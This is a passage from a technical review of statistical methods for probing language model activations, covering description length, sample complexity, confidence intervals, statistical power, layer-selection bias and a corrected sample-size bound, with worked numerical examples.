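where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and j runs over the labels in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The total approximates the area under the loss-data curve from 0 to n. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data.

Consider two invented layers, A and B, and a property with two classes. Losses are in bits, so an even guess costs 1.

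| Training labels | Loss for layer A | Loss for layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

The first 50 labels take 50 bits for either layer. For layer A, the next 50 take 50 × 0.60 = 30 bits, the next 100 take 100 × 0.55 = 55, and the next 200 take 200 × 0.50 = 100, for a total of 235 bits for 400 labels. For layer B, the total is 50 + 45 + 75 + 110 = 280 bits. Another 400 labels add 192 bits for A and 120 for B, which brings the totals to 427 for A and 400 for B.

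Description length is shorter for layer A with 400 labels but for layer B with 800. By 400 labels the probe on layer B has a much lower loss than the probe on layer A, but its description length still includes the extra bits used to encode earlier labels. Description length also depends on the block boundaries. The last 400 labels are all encoded with a probe trained on the first 400, and smaller blocks would shorten the total. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses prequential coding but updates its model after every ten examples, so its totals would not be comparable with totals from large blocks.

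Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, by probing for parts of speech with about 950,000 training words. Layer 0 of ELMo gives a word the same vector in every sentence, while layers 1 and 2 take the context into account. Layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy, and which scored higher depended on the random seed. With one seed, layer 1 scored 97.48% and layer 2 scored 97.31%; with another, layer 1 scored 97.38% and layer 2 scored 97.48%. Their description lengths differed clearly, at 96,000 bits for layer 1 and 115,000 for layer 2, and this ranking held for all five seeds. Description length also distinguished real parts of speech from randomly assigned ones under ten probe settings, while accuracy often did not.

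None of these checks varied the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues did so, with the same model, task and type of probe:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at n = 461 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Loss at n = 474,838 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length at n = 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length at n = 474,838 | 92,400 | 52,600 | 65,500 |

(Loss and description length use natural logarithms, so one unit of either is 1.44 bits.) Description length ranks layer 0 first with 461 examples and layer 1 first, by a wide margin, with 474,838. Loss ranks layer 1 first at both sizes, although its lead of 0.01 at the small size is too small to be meaningful with four runs per size. Layers 0 and 2 swap places in the loss ranking. A likely explanation is that many words nearly always have the same part of speech, which a probe can learn from fixed word vectors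 with few examples. The probe needs context for ambiguous words, and it takes more examples to learn how to use that context.

With 31,936 MNIST training images, the probe on raw pixels had overtaken the probe on the autoencoder's eight numbers in loss, 0.10 against 0.13. But its description length was still longer, 5,002 against 4,898, because it had performed worse when trained on fewer images.

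### Measures that can report too little data

Description length always yields a ranking, even when every probe is still poor. Whitney and colleagues therefore propose fixing the quality of the probe in advance instead of the number of examples. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest training size that achieves it:

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

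The surplus description length adds up only the loss above ε, for as long as there is any:

SDL = Σₙ max( 0, L(n) − ε )

where n runs from 1 upwards without limit. Once the curve has dropped to ε and stays there, further examples add nothing, so neither measure depends on how much data the researcher happened to collect beyond that point.

In the invented example with ε = 0.40 bits, layer B meets the target at 400 labels. Its surplus is 0.60 × 50 for the first block, then 0.50 × 50, 0.35 × 100 and 0.15 × 200, a total of 120 bits. Layer A is still at 0.47 bits after 800 labels. Its surplus so far is 107 bits and growing, so the correct report is "more than 107 bits" and "more than 800 labels". The 107 bits is only a lower bound, so its being less than 120 doesn't show that layer A is better.

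On the real data, Whitney and colleagues set the target, ε, to 0.1. With 461 examples, no ELMo layer reached it, so the result for each was "more than 461" and a researcher would have known not to rank them yet. With the large dataset, layer 1 reached the target at 237,967 examples and layer 2 at 474,838, but layer 0 did not reach it. For MNIST, 60 images were too few for any of the three representations. With more data, the photograph network needed 3,395 images and the pixels needed 31,936, while the autoencoder's representation still did not reach the target.

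However, the choice of threshold can change which layer ranks higher. In the invented example, raising ε from 0.40 to 0.52 bits puts layer A ahead, because it reaches the threshold with 200 labels and layer B needs 400. With ELMo, layer 0 would also have met a threshold of 0.2. If ε is lower than any probe could achieve, both measures are infinite for every layer. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing ε on the application's requirements or, for research, on the loss of a large model trained on the raw data. Either is better than an arbitrary number, but many probing claims involve no application, and researchers haven't agreed on what loss would count as "found".

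Both measures also depend on the choice of probe, as accuracy and description length do. In the parity example, a probe that can solve the equations needs a few dozen examples to learn the task from the raw string, but no number is enough for a logistic regression. Whitney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks fix a standard probe, and mention combining several probes as future work.

A curve up to n = 800 requires no labels beyond the 800 and little computation; the ELMo measurements took about an hour on one graphics processor. Precise values can require much more data. Whitney and colleagues prove that their search for the ε sample complexity works if it averages over 2 ln(20k/δ)/ε² independent training sets at each size it tries, where k is the number of search rounds and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. For one round, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is about 1,200 separate training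 sets per size. In their experiments, they used four or eight random subsets of a single dataset and reported the first size on their grid that met the target. The MNIST sizes were spaced by a factor of about 1.6, so a reported value of 31,936 images means somewhere between about 20,000 and 31,936.

### Learning curves on current models

ELMo and the encoders that Eger and colleagues ranked are now dated. Curves for current language models have appeared only recently, mostly in research on safety monitoring. The most extensive come from Wu and Wei, who probed 20 models from five families for six properties, including whether a statement is true and whether a request is harmful. They measure error as 1 − AUROC, so lower is better. Each point is based on three training runs, and every test set has 36,000 examples.

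They also list how many labels a probe needs for a given error, which is the ε sample complexity with a different measure of error. These are their figures for true and false statements on models of the Qwen2.5 family, using a probe that reads every layer and every token:

| Probed model | Error of 0.20 | Error of 0.15 | Error of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 310,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
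| 7 billion | 6,200 | 16,000 | Not reached |
| 14 billion | 2,100 | 3,700 | 17,000 |
| 32 billion | 4,700 | 6,800 | 9,900 |
| 72 billion | 480 | 790 | 2,900 |

"Not reached" means that a million labels were not enough to reach that error. In the rows for 14 and 32 billion parameters, which model ranks higher depends on the error threshold. The 14-billion model needs fewer labels to reach an error of 0.20 or 0.15, but the 32-billion model needs fewer to reach 0.10. Their ranking reverses somewhere between 6,800 and 9,900 labels, so a study with 5,000 labels would have concluded that truth is easier to read from the smaller model.

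Wu and Wei summarize their measurements with a formula:

E(N, n) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + n√N)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, E(N) is the floor for a model of that size, and B is a constant for the model family, task and type of probe. Within a family, the formula predicts that the larger model is better at every n, so it cannot reproduce the crossing. It does give the general trend. For the Qwen2.5 models and true statements, it typically differs from the measured error by 0.03.

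In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the probe needs about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor. In the largest, it needs about 240, even though the probe has 655,360 weights there and only 21,504 in the smallest. As in Li and Kim's results, larger models are easier to probe despite their greater width. A small training set therefore puts small models at an extra disadvantage, and some of the apparent gap between small and large models will disappear with more labels.

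The ranking of probe types also depends on the number of labels. Wu and Wei compared the probe that reads everything with a logistic regression on the last token of one layer. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression was better with fewer than 9,100 labels, and the larger probe was better with more. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression led by 0.28 in AUROC with 32 labels, but the two differed by less than 0.005 with a million. The best way to combine tokens also depended on the number of labels. Reading only the last token worked best with 100 labels, but learning a weight for each of the last 64 positions worked better with 10,000.

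Training size matters less on easier datasets. Wu and Wei also ran the larger probe on public safety datasets, and on seven of the 14 they examined most closely, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with only 32 labels. None of the 14 had more than 31,623 labels available for training. Wu and Wei made their own datasets difficult by using pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label, so the label counts from their datasets probably overstate how many an easier task needs.

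The comparison can also be between properties. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on between 10 and 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to recognize high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four models wrote the conversations, either from a general description of the property or from a detailed one that listed the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The probed model was Gemma 3 27B, and each score is an average over repeated random draws. Some of the AUROCs were:

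| Property | Who wrote the training data | Description | 80 conversations | 590 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Detailed | 0.913 | 0.928 |
| Instruction followed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Detailed | 0.724 | 0.932 |
| Instruction followed | Llama 3.3 70B | Detailed | 0.803 | 0.879 |
| Instruction followed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | General | 0.592 | 0.789 |
| Instruction followed | Llama 3.3 70B | General | 0.778 | 0.712 |

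With 80 conversations from DeepSeek, high stakes look far easier to detect than instruction following, but with 590 the two look equally easy. A paper that used only 80 could easily have described the gap as a difference in how the model represents the two properties. The better source of training data for instruction following also changes, from Llama at 80 conversations to DeepSeek at 590, whichever description the writers had.

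Surplus description length and ε sample complexity, the measures built on the curve, assume that a probe does not get worse as it gets more examples. The last row violates this assumption. With general instructions and Llama as the writer, AUROC falls from 0.778 with 80 conversations to 0.712 with 590. If the target were 0.75, the sample complexity would be 80 conversations or fewer, yet a probe trained on 590 would miss the target. Whitney and colleagues' assumption is reasonable when the training and test examples come from the same source. Here they came from different sources, and the additional training data may have taught the probe patterns in Llama's writing that the test conversations lacked.

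For high-stakes situations, the curves in Checkervarty's study levelled off at between 110 and 170 conversations with detailed descriptions, though the averages still moved by 0.004 to 0.009 between 170 and 590. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which introduced the property and most of the test data, reports a mean AUROC of 0.913 for a probe on Gemma 3 27B and 0.916 for one on Llama 3.3 70B. This difference of 0.003 is smaller than those movements, so it would be unwise to rank the two models by it. The gap between these scores and the 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B is larger, but without a curve one can't tell how much of it more examples would have closed.

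In the smallest training sets, the number of examples of the rarer class matters most. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using one to 150 spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or 1,750 of them. Using all 1,750 raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 when there were one to ten spam emails, and by 0.000 when there were 50 to 150. In a test of dishonest answers, the corresponding gains were 0.055 and 0.007. When the spam probes were applied to text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 at the smaller sizes but lowered it by 0.011 at the larger ones. As in Wu and Wei's data, larger models often needed fewer examples, though Tyagi and Heimersheim tried only one layer per model, and spam is an easy concept for a modern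 language model.

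## How precisely a test set measures a probe

Every point on a learning curve is an estimate, because researchers can test a probe on only a limited number of examples. In the invented study of past tense, the probe at layer 8 got 174 of 200 test sentences right. Another 200 sentences would probably have given a slightly different figure, and researchers can estimate the size of this variation with a standard formula.

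Score each sentence 1 if the probe is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the probe's true accuracy on all sentences of this kind is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). The average of m independent scores has a variance m times smaller, and the square root of that variance is the standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / m )

The researcher doesn't know p, so she uses the observed 0.87 instead. With m = 200, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. An average of many scores falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time, so her 95% confidence interval extends 4.7 points either way, from 82.3% to 91.7%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many sentences.

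Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of standard error for language model evaluations generally. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that it is too small when there are fewer than a few hundred test items. They simulated test sets with known true accuracies, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula works worst when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A probe that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which computes the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of the observed one. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For 174 out of 200, it runs from 81.6% to 91.0%, so the choice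 of method makes little difference in the invented study.

The precision of an AUROC depends on the size of both classes. For a probe near chance, the standard error is approximately

SE(AUROC) ≈ √( (m₁ + m₀ + 1) / (12 m₁ m₀) )

where m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of test examples in the two classes. With 100 of each it is 0.041, but with ten of one and 190 of the other it is 0.094, although both test sets have 200 examples.

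### Test sentences, training sentences and seeds

The 4.7-point interval describes a single fitted probe, as do the intervals that Wang and colleagues reported for grammaticality. A different set of 800 training sentences would have produced a different probe.

Suppose the researcher could refit the probe on many fresh training sets of 800, and its true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The errors from the test set and the training set add as squares, so the combined standard error is √(2.4² + 1.5²) = 2.8 points, and the interval grows to 5.5 points either way. With 20,000 test sentences, the part due to the test set would shrink to 0.24 points, but the combined standard error would still be 1.5. The researcher can measure the part due to the training set only by repeating the training on different samples.

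Many papers repeat their experiments with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. What this measures depends on what the seed controls. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has one best solution, so a new seed doesn't change the result unless it changes the data or the split. A neural probe starts from random weights and can reach a different solution each time. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 16 models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, and used the seed to choose the words. In a check with three seeds on five models, the standard deviation of accuracy was as high as 4.2 points.

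The spread across seeds is not a confidence interval either. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* gives this warning about its own error bars, which show one standard deviation across three seeds. In one of its experiments, a probe averaged 83.1%, with individual seeds ranging from 80.8% to 85.6% and a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations, or six points, either way, assuming the runs are independent and normally distributed.

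### Two probes on the same sentences

The probe at layer 4 scored 84%, or 168 out of 200. If the two probes had been tested on separate sets of 200 sentences, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.4² + 2.6²) = 3.5 points, and the interval for the three-point gap would run from −3.9 to +9.9. But both probes labelled the same sentences, and some sentences are hard for both. Comparing the probes sentence by sentence removes much of this shared variation. Suppose the results were:

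| | Layer 4 right | Layer 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 right | 156 | 18 |
| Layer 8 wrong | 12 | 14 |

The 156 sentences that both probes got right and the 14 that both got wrong don't help to decide which is better. On the other 30, exactly one probe was right. If the layers were equally good, each of these disagreements would be as likely to favour layer 4 as layer 8, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from half and half:

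χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of sentences that only one of the probes got right. Here χ² is (18 − 12)² / 30 = 1.2. It would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, and the p-value is 0.27. The corresponding 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.4 to +8.4 points, which is narrower than the interval for separate test sets but still includes zero.

The formula needs counts, but Zhu and colleagues print it with proportions, as does *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), on which they base their power analysis. With proportions, the example gives (0.09 − 0.06)² / 0.15 = 0.006, which is too small by a factor of m = 200. A researcher who compared this statistic with 3.84 would never find a significant result, because the statistic cannot exceed 1 when computed from proportions. Both papers report plausible rates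 of significant results, so their software must have used counts.

### How large a test set a small gap needs

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. The probability that a test detects a gap of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two probes scored on the same items, the required number is approximately

m ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (q − δ²) / δ²

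Here δ is the true gap and q is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. This is Miller's sample-size formula applied to answers that are either right or wrong. For a three-point gap and 15% disagreement, it gives 7.85 × 0.1491 / 0.0009, or about 1,300 test sentences. With the 200 sentences in the invented study, the power is about 20%, so about four in five such studies would miss a real three-point gap.

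| True gap | 10% disagreement | 15% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 11,800 | 23,500 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,300 | 2,600 |
| 5 points | 310 | 460 | 930 |

Neighbouring layers often make the same mistakes, so comparing them can take fewer examples than comparing two unrelated models with the same gap.

Card and colleagues estimate power by simulation, which also works for scores whose power has no convenient formula. The researcher assumes a true gap in accuracy and a rate of disagreement between the probes. If the gap is three points and the rate is 15%, each simulated sentence has a 9% chance that only the layer 8 probe is right, a 6% chance that only the layer 4 probe is right, and an 85% chance that both are right or both are wrong. She draws m sentences with these probabilities, runs McNemar's test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The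 power is the share of simulated studies that find a significant difference in the right direction.

In their example, a new system is two points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90% of the items. The power to detect this difference is about 25% with 500 test items and nearly 80% with 2,000.

Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the true gap. With 30 disagreements among 200 sentences, McNemar's test is significant only if the split is at least 21 to 9, a gap of six points. If the true gap is three points, every significant result with 30 disagreements overstates it by at least a factor of two. In Card and colleagues' example, significant results exaggerate the true gap by an average factor of 1.9 with 500 items and 1.1 with 2,000. When journals and conferences favour significant findings, the published gaps from small test sets will tend to be too large.

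Card and colleagues found that test sets in language research are often too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers report. For MRPC, a paraphrase recognition test with 1,725 items, they estimated that a system would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points to have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement (80% power). Papers claiming a new best result on MRPC had reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of 57 such claims across several benchmarks had adequate power.

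They also advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed gap, because the result is just the p-value in another form. The assumed gap should come from earlier work, a pilot study or a judgement about which differences matter.

When Zhu and colleagues compared probes of BERT and averaged word vectors on the tense task, 1,024 test sentences did not give 80% power, but 4,096 did. Their training set was always four times as large as the test set, so it also grew, from 4,096 sentences to 16,384. The increase in power could therefore have come from more precise measurement, better-trained probes, or both.

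### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best score. Even if no layer encodes the property, at least one will usually score above chance.

Suppose the probes on a model's 40 layers each have a true accuracy of 50% and make independent errors. With 100 test items, each score has a standard error of five percentage points. The largest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer is expected to score about 61%. With 10,000 items, the standard error is half a point and the expected best score is about 51%. Testing only the best layer for significance does not correct for having chosen it from 40, because the chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided test at the 5% level is 87%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of layers. *evalci* (2026), a software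 library for comparing evaluations, automatically applies a refined version of this correction to all the comparisons it runs.

The scores of real layers are correlated because each layer adds to the output of the layers before it, and this lowers the expected excess. If the scores of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected excess with 100 items would fall from 10.8 points to 4.8. Acharya and colleagues measured the effect on real models, with about 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model. The best layer was between 0.1 and 1.9 points more accurate than a layer chosen on other data, depending on the task. That difference is small for a property that a probe detects with 90% accuracy, but it could determine which of two models scores higher.

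The remedy is to choose the layer without using the examples that produce the final score. In nested selection, the researcher sets aside part of the data as an outer test set and compares the layers by cross-validation on the rest. (In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a probe trained on the other four.) She then refits the probe at the best-scoring layer on all the data outside the outer test set and scores it once on that set. She repeats this with other outer test sets and averages the scores. The average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, which may differ from one outer test set to the next.

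*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* does this for its AUROC of 0.881, choosing the layer and the penalty on large weights together. A single round of selection is enough when the test data come from a separate source. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses its layer by cross-validation on the training data and evaluates the probe on other datasets.

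Cross-validation doesn't remove the bias if the score used to choose a probe is also the one reported. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into multi-step arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. For every layer, they tried the last token and the average over all tokens, giving 74 candidates for Qwen2.5-3B. They chose the candidate with the highest mean AUROC in five-fold cross-validation and reported that AUROC, without describing an outer test set.

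The paper's conclusion that probes can detect the errors still holds. The best probe's AUROC was at least 0.985 for every model, while no signal from the models' output probabilities scored above 0.694. The location of the best layer is much less certain. For the last token in Qwen2.5-3B, the best layer is 22 in the main results, 26 in a check on how the data were split, and 27 in a comparison of ways to combine tokens, with AUROCs between 0.991 and 0.995. The best-scoring layer is therefore weak evidence about where the model represents the error.

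Even careful layer selection can leak a little information from the test data. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three parts and chose the layer for each part by probe accuracy on the other two. But as the paper acknowledges, the training data for those probes included words from the part being scored.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) concludes from nested cross-validation that its selection did not inflate its results. For two models, the AUROC from ordinary cross-validation differed from the nested result by +0.005 and −0.026. However, the ordinary version fixed the number of dimensions at eight instead of reporting the best result from the ten numbers tried, so the comparison provides little evidence about the bias from reporting the best result.

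### Examples that share a template or a fact

The formulas so far assume that the test examples are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 test sentences came from 20 templates, with ten sentences per template that differ only in their names and nouns. If the probe gets one sentence wrong, it will probably get others from the same template wrong too. When k examples share a template and their scores have correlation r, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. With r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 sentences then give about as much precision as 54 independent ones, and the interval around 87% widens from ±4.7 points to ±9.

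The researcher doesn't have to guess r. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which is approximately

SE = (1/m) √( Σ_g ( Σ_i (sᵢ − s̄) )² )

where sᵢ is the score on example i and s̄ is the average score. The inner sum adds up the deviations within group g before squaring, so errors that occur together count for more than errors that cancel out. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller obtained a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On another reading test, RACE-H, the clustered standard error was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

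For AUROC and other scores that aren't simple averages, the researcher can resample whole groups. With 20 templates of ten sentences each, she draws 20 templates at random, allowing repeats, and includes all ten sentences each time a template is drawn. She computes the score on the resulting test set, repeats this at least a thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. To compare two probes, she computes the gap between their scores on each resampled set. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) resamples medical facts this way, keeping the true and false versions of each fact together.

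When Goel and colleagues kept all versions of an arithmetic problem on the same side of the train-test split, their AUROCs changed by at most 0.003. This is good evidence that memorized problems did not inflate the scores. But the versions of one problem are still not independent test examples, so the confidence intervals must also be calculated with those versions grouped together.

No method can make up for having very few groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, intervals from clustered standard errors also contained the true value too rarely when the dataset was small. In an extreme case, *PRISM* (2026) chose a layer for each of three models using 2,560 responses per model, which came from 16 scenarios in 11 families. For Qwen, only two of the responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family, so that family provides the only evidence of whether the probe can recognize unsafe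 behaviour in that model. The paper warns that its probe scores don't account for the choice of the best layer and don't independently confirm that choice, especially for Qwen.

### Showing that a property is not found

A probe that scores no better than chance may have had too few test examples to show a modest effect. Suppose a probe gets 100 of 200 balanced sentences right. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%, so its true accuracy could still be 55%. The researcher should decide before seeing the results whether 55% would count as finding the property.

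To support the claim "X is not found in Y", a researcher needs to choose the smallest effect that would matter and use a test set large enough to rule it out. If the threshold is 55% accuracy and the probe's true accuracy is 50%, about 620 balanced sentences give an 80% chance that the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval will fall below 55%. If the upper limit is above 55%, the result is inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests, called equivalence tests, with bounds fixed in advance.

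Goel and colleagues report that probes which detect an error well are uninformative about whether it will spoil the model's final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Such a claim of absence depends on how small an effect the test set could detect. The paper mentions 258 responses per model in three conditions, which implies 86 problems. With no error inserted, Qwen3-4B in its standard mode solved 29.1% of them, or 25. The error can be blamed for a failure only on a problem the model could otherwise solve, so if the AUROC comes from these problems, it compares at most 25 failures with the rest. Even with all 25 failures and the other 61 problems for comparison, the standard error would be about 0.07. The test would have 80% power only for a true AUROC of about 0.69 or more, and the reported 0.47 is compatible with a true value of 0.60. Detecting 0.60 reliably would take about 130 failures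 and 130 comparison problems, all independent.

The probes predicted failure far less well than they detected errors. But Goel and colleagues tested a probe trained to detect errors, at the layer where it detected them best. A probe trained to predict failure, perhaps at another layer, might have succeeded.

The same problem arises when comparing two probes. Zhu and colleagues compared a logistic regression with a small neural network on the task of spotting two swapped words, and even 16,384 test sentences did not give enough statistical power to distinguish them. They concluded that the comparison "collapses", their term for the two configurations being identical. An upper limit on the difference would have been more informative. If the two probes disagreed on 15% of the sentences, for example, a test set of that size would measure the difference in accuracy to within about 0.6 percentage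 points.

Even a precise result near chance applies only to the kind of probe, the training size and the activations that the researcher tried. As Acharya and colleagues point out, a property that a linear probe can't detect at one token may still be present at another token or in a nonlinear form. Such a result could support the claim that a logistic regression trained on 800 sentences does not reach 55% accuracy on the last token at layer 8.

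## Estimating in advance how many examples a comparison needs

The power calculation for the invented study gives a test set of about 1,300 sentences, but the researcher must first name the gap she wants to detect, and she must choose the training size separately. Zhu and colleagues proposed a method that takes the gap from a small pilot study and converts it into a training size. Their formula contains a counting error, so its guarantee does not hold, but the method still provides a usable rule of thumb.

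### From a pilot gap to a training size

The researcher specifies two probing configurations, collects a small labelled dataset, and trains and scores both probes. The difference between their scores is the pilot gap, g. If g is tiny, say half a percentage point, Zhu and colleagues advise her to repeat the pilot and check whether there is any difference to study. Otherwise she takes half of g as the largest error she will tolerate in each probe, and uses a theorem from learning theory to find the training size that keeps the error below that limit. Then she adds development and test data. If the training, development and test sets have relative sizes η : 1 : 1, the total is (1 + 2/η) times the training size, or 1.5 times with the η = 4 that Zhu and colleagues used.

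The error here is the difference, due to limited training data, between the true accuracy of the fitted probe and that of the best possible probe of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues say on their conference poster that with enough training examples, this error will almost certainly not change the result of the comparison. This assumes that the best possible probes really are g apart, which a pilot can't establish. If they are, requiring the error to be below half the gap is stricter than necessary. A fitted probe can't be more accurate than the best one, so any error smaller than the whole gap would preserve the ranking, and that takes only a quarter as many training examples.

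The theorem is a generalization bound, a limit on how far a fitted classifier is likely to be from the best one:

P( |R(f̂) − R(f\*)| > B √( 2 ln(2|F|/α) / n ) ) < α

Here f̂ is the probe with the best accuracy on the n training examples, f\* is the best possible probe, and R is true accuracy. |F| is the number of different probes that the computer could represent. α is the accepted probability of failure (δ in the paper), and B is the largest possible score, which is 1 for accuracy.

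Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive the same bound in two steps. For a single probe chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on the training examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε/2 is at most 2 exp(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens to any of the |F| probes is at most |F| times as large. If it happens to none of them, the probe that looks best on the training examples is at most ε worse than the best possible one. Setting 2|F| exp(−nε²/2) equal to α and solving for n gives

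n = 2 ln(2|F|/α) / ε²

and with ε = g/2 this becomes n = 8 ln(2|F|/α) / g².

### Counting the possible probes

Zhu and colleagues set α to 10⁻⁸ and assume that the computer stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which can take 2³² values. A logistic regression on activations of width d has d + 1 weights, including the constant. The preprint of their paper gives the number of possible probes as 2³² × (d + 1).

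But the options for separate weights multiply. Two weights can take 2³² × 2³² combinations of values, and d + 1 weights can take 2 to the power 32(d + 1). (Three switches with two positions each have eight settings, not six.) Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count this way in their own example, where d parameters of 64 bits give up to 2 to the power 64d classifiers. The correction changes the results enormously:

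| | Count as printed | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| Possible probes at width 4,096 | 2³² × 4,097 | 2 to the power 131,104 |
| Largest likely error with n = 65,536 | 0.039 | 1.67 |
| Training size for an error of 0.05 | 40,000 | 73 million |
| Training size for a gap g at width 768 | 384 / g² | 137,000 / g² |

Two accuracies can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.67 is uninformative. The 73 million examples would be about 600 times the size of a whole SentEval task. For the three-point gap in the invented study, the printed formula gives about 426,000 training sentences and the corrected formula gives about 152 million.

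The training sizes that Zhu and colleagues recommend follow from the wrong count, so the error is more than a misprint. The ACL Anthology, which hosts the conference version of their paper, lists no correction.

The wrong count also understates how many more training examples a more flexible probe needs. One of their comparisons is between a logistic regression with 769 weights and a small neural network with 15,401. Under the printed formula, the network needs only 6% more training examples than the regression for the same error, but with the right count it needs 20 times as many.

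The printed formula can fail. In the idealized case of two spherical clouds, with activation vectors of 24,576 numbers, classes 0.7 standard deviations apart and 100,000 training examples, the best possible accuracy is 63.7%. A probe built from the difference between the class averages, which on average no linear probe can beat in this setting, typically gets 58.0%, a shortfall of 5.7 points. Yet according to the formula, the chance of a shortfall above 3.2 points is less than one in 100 million.

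The corrected formula is valid but far too cautious for most purposes, because it has to hold even for the worst possible data. If the width is 768 and the classes are 1.5 standard deviations apart, 20,000 training examples bring the probe to within 0.7 points of its best possible accuracy, but the corrected bound is still uninformative at that size.

This leaves a rule of thumb that, for a logistic regression on BERT, the number of examples needed is about 384 divided by the squared gap. The 384 is partly arbitrary, since it would be 260 with an α of 0.05 instead of 10⁻⁸.

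Even if the count were right, the theorem may not apply to a logistic regression probe. It concerns the probe with the fewest errors on the training examples, but logistic regression minimizes cross-entropy, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy need not have the fewest errors. R is also the true accuracy, whereas a researcher sees only the accuracy on her test set. The bound doesn't account for the error in that estimate, so the test size depends only on the chosen ratio η.

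Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to other scores. When the score is the difference between accuracy on the task and accuracy on a control task, the errors in the two accuracies can add up, so achieving the same tolerance requires four times as many training examples. For description length, they multiply the error by an unspecified constant and by n/t₁, the size of the whole dataset divided by the size of the first block. If the first block is 0.1% of the data, this ratio is 1,000, and the bound is too loose to use for planning.

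### Recommended sizes and sufficient sizes

To test their recommendations, Zhu and colleagues drew subsets of different sizes from SentEval and treated each as a pilot. They trained probes with five random seeds on each subset, estimated the power of McNemar's test by simulation, and looked for the size at which power reached 80%. In one case, they compared BERT with a copy they had damaged by training it for 200 steps on sentences with scrambled tokens.

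| Comparison | Task | Training size that gave enough power | Recommended training size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT | Swapped words | 1,024 | 17,331 to 49,647 |
| BERT and averaged word vectors | Tense | 16,384 | 158,315 to 4,600,037 |
| BERT and InferSent | Sentence length | About 3,000 | 10,285 to 95,156 |
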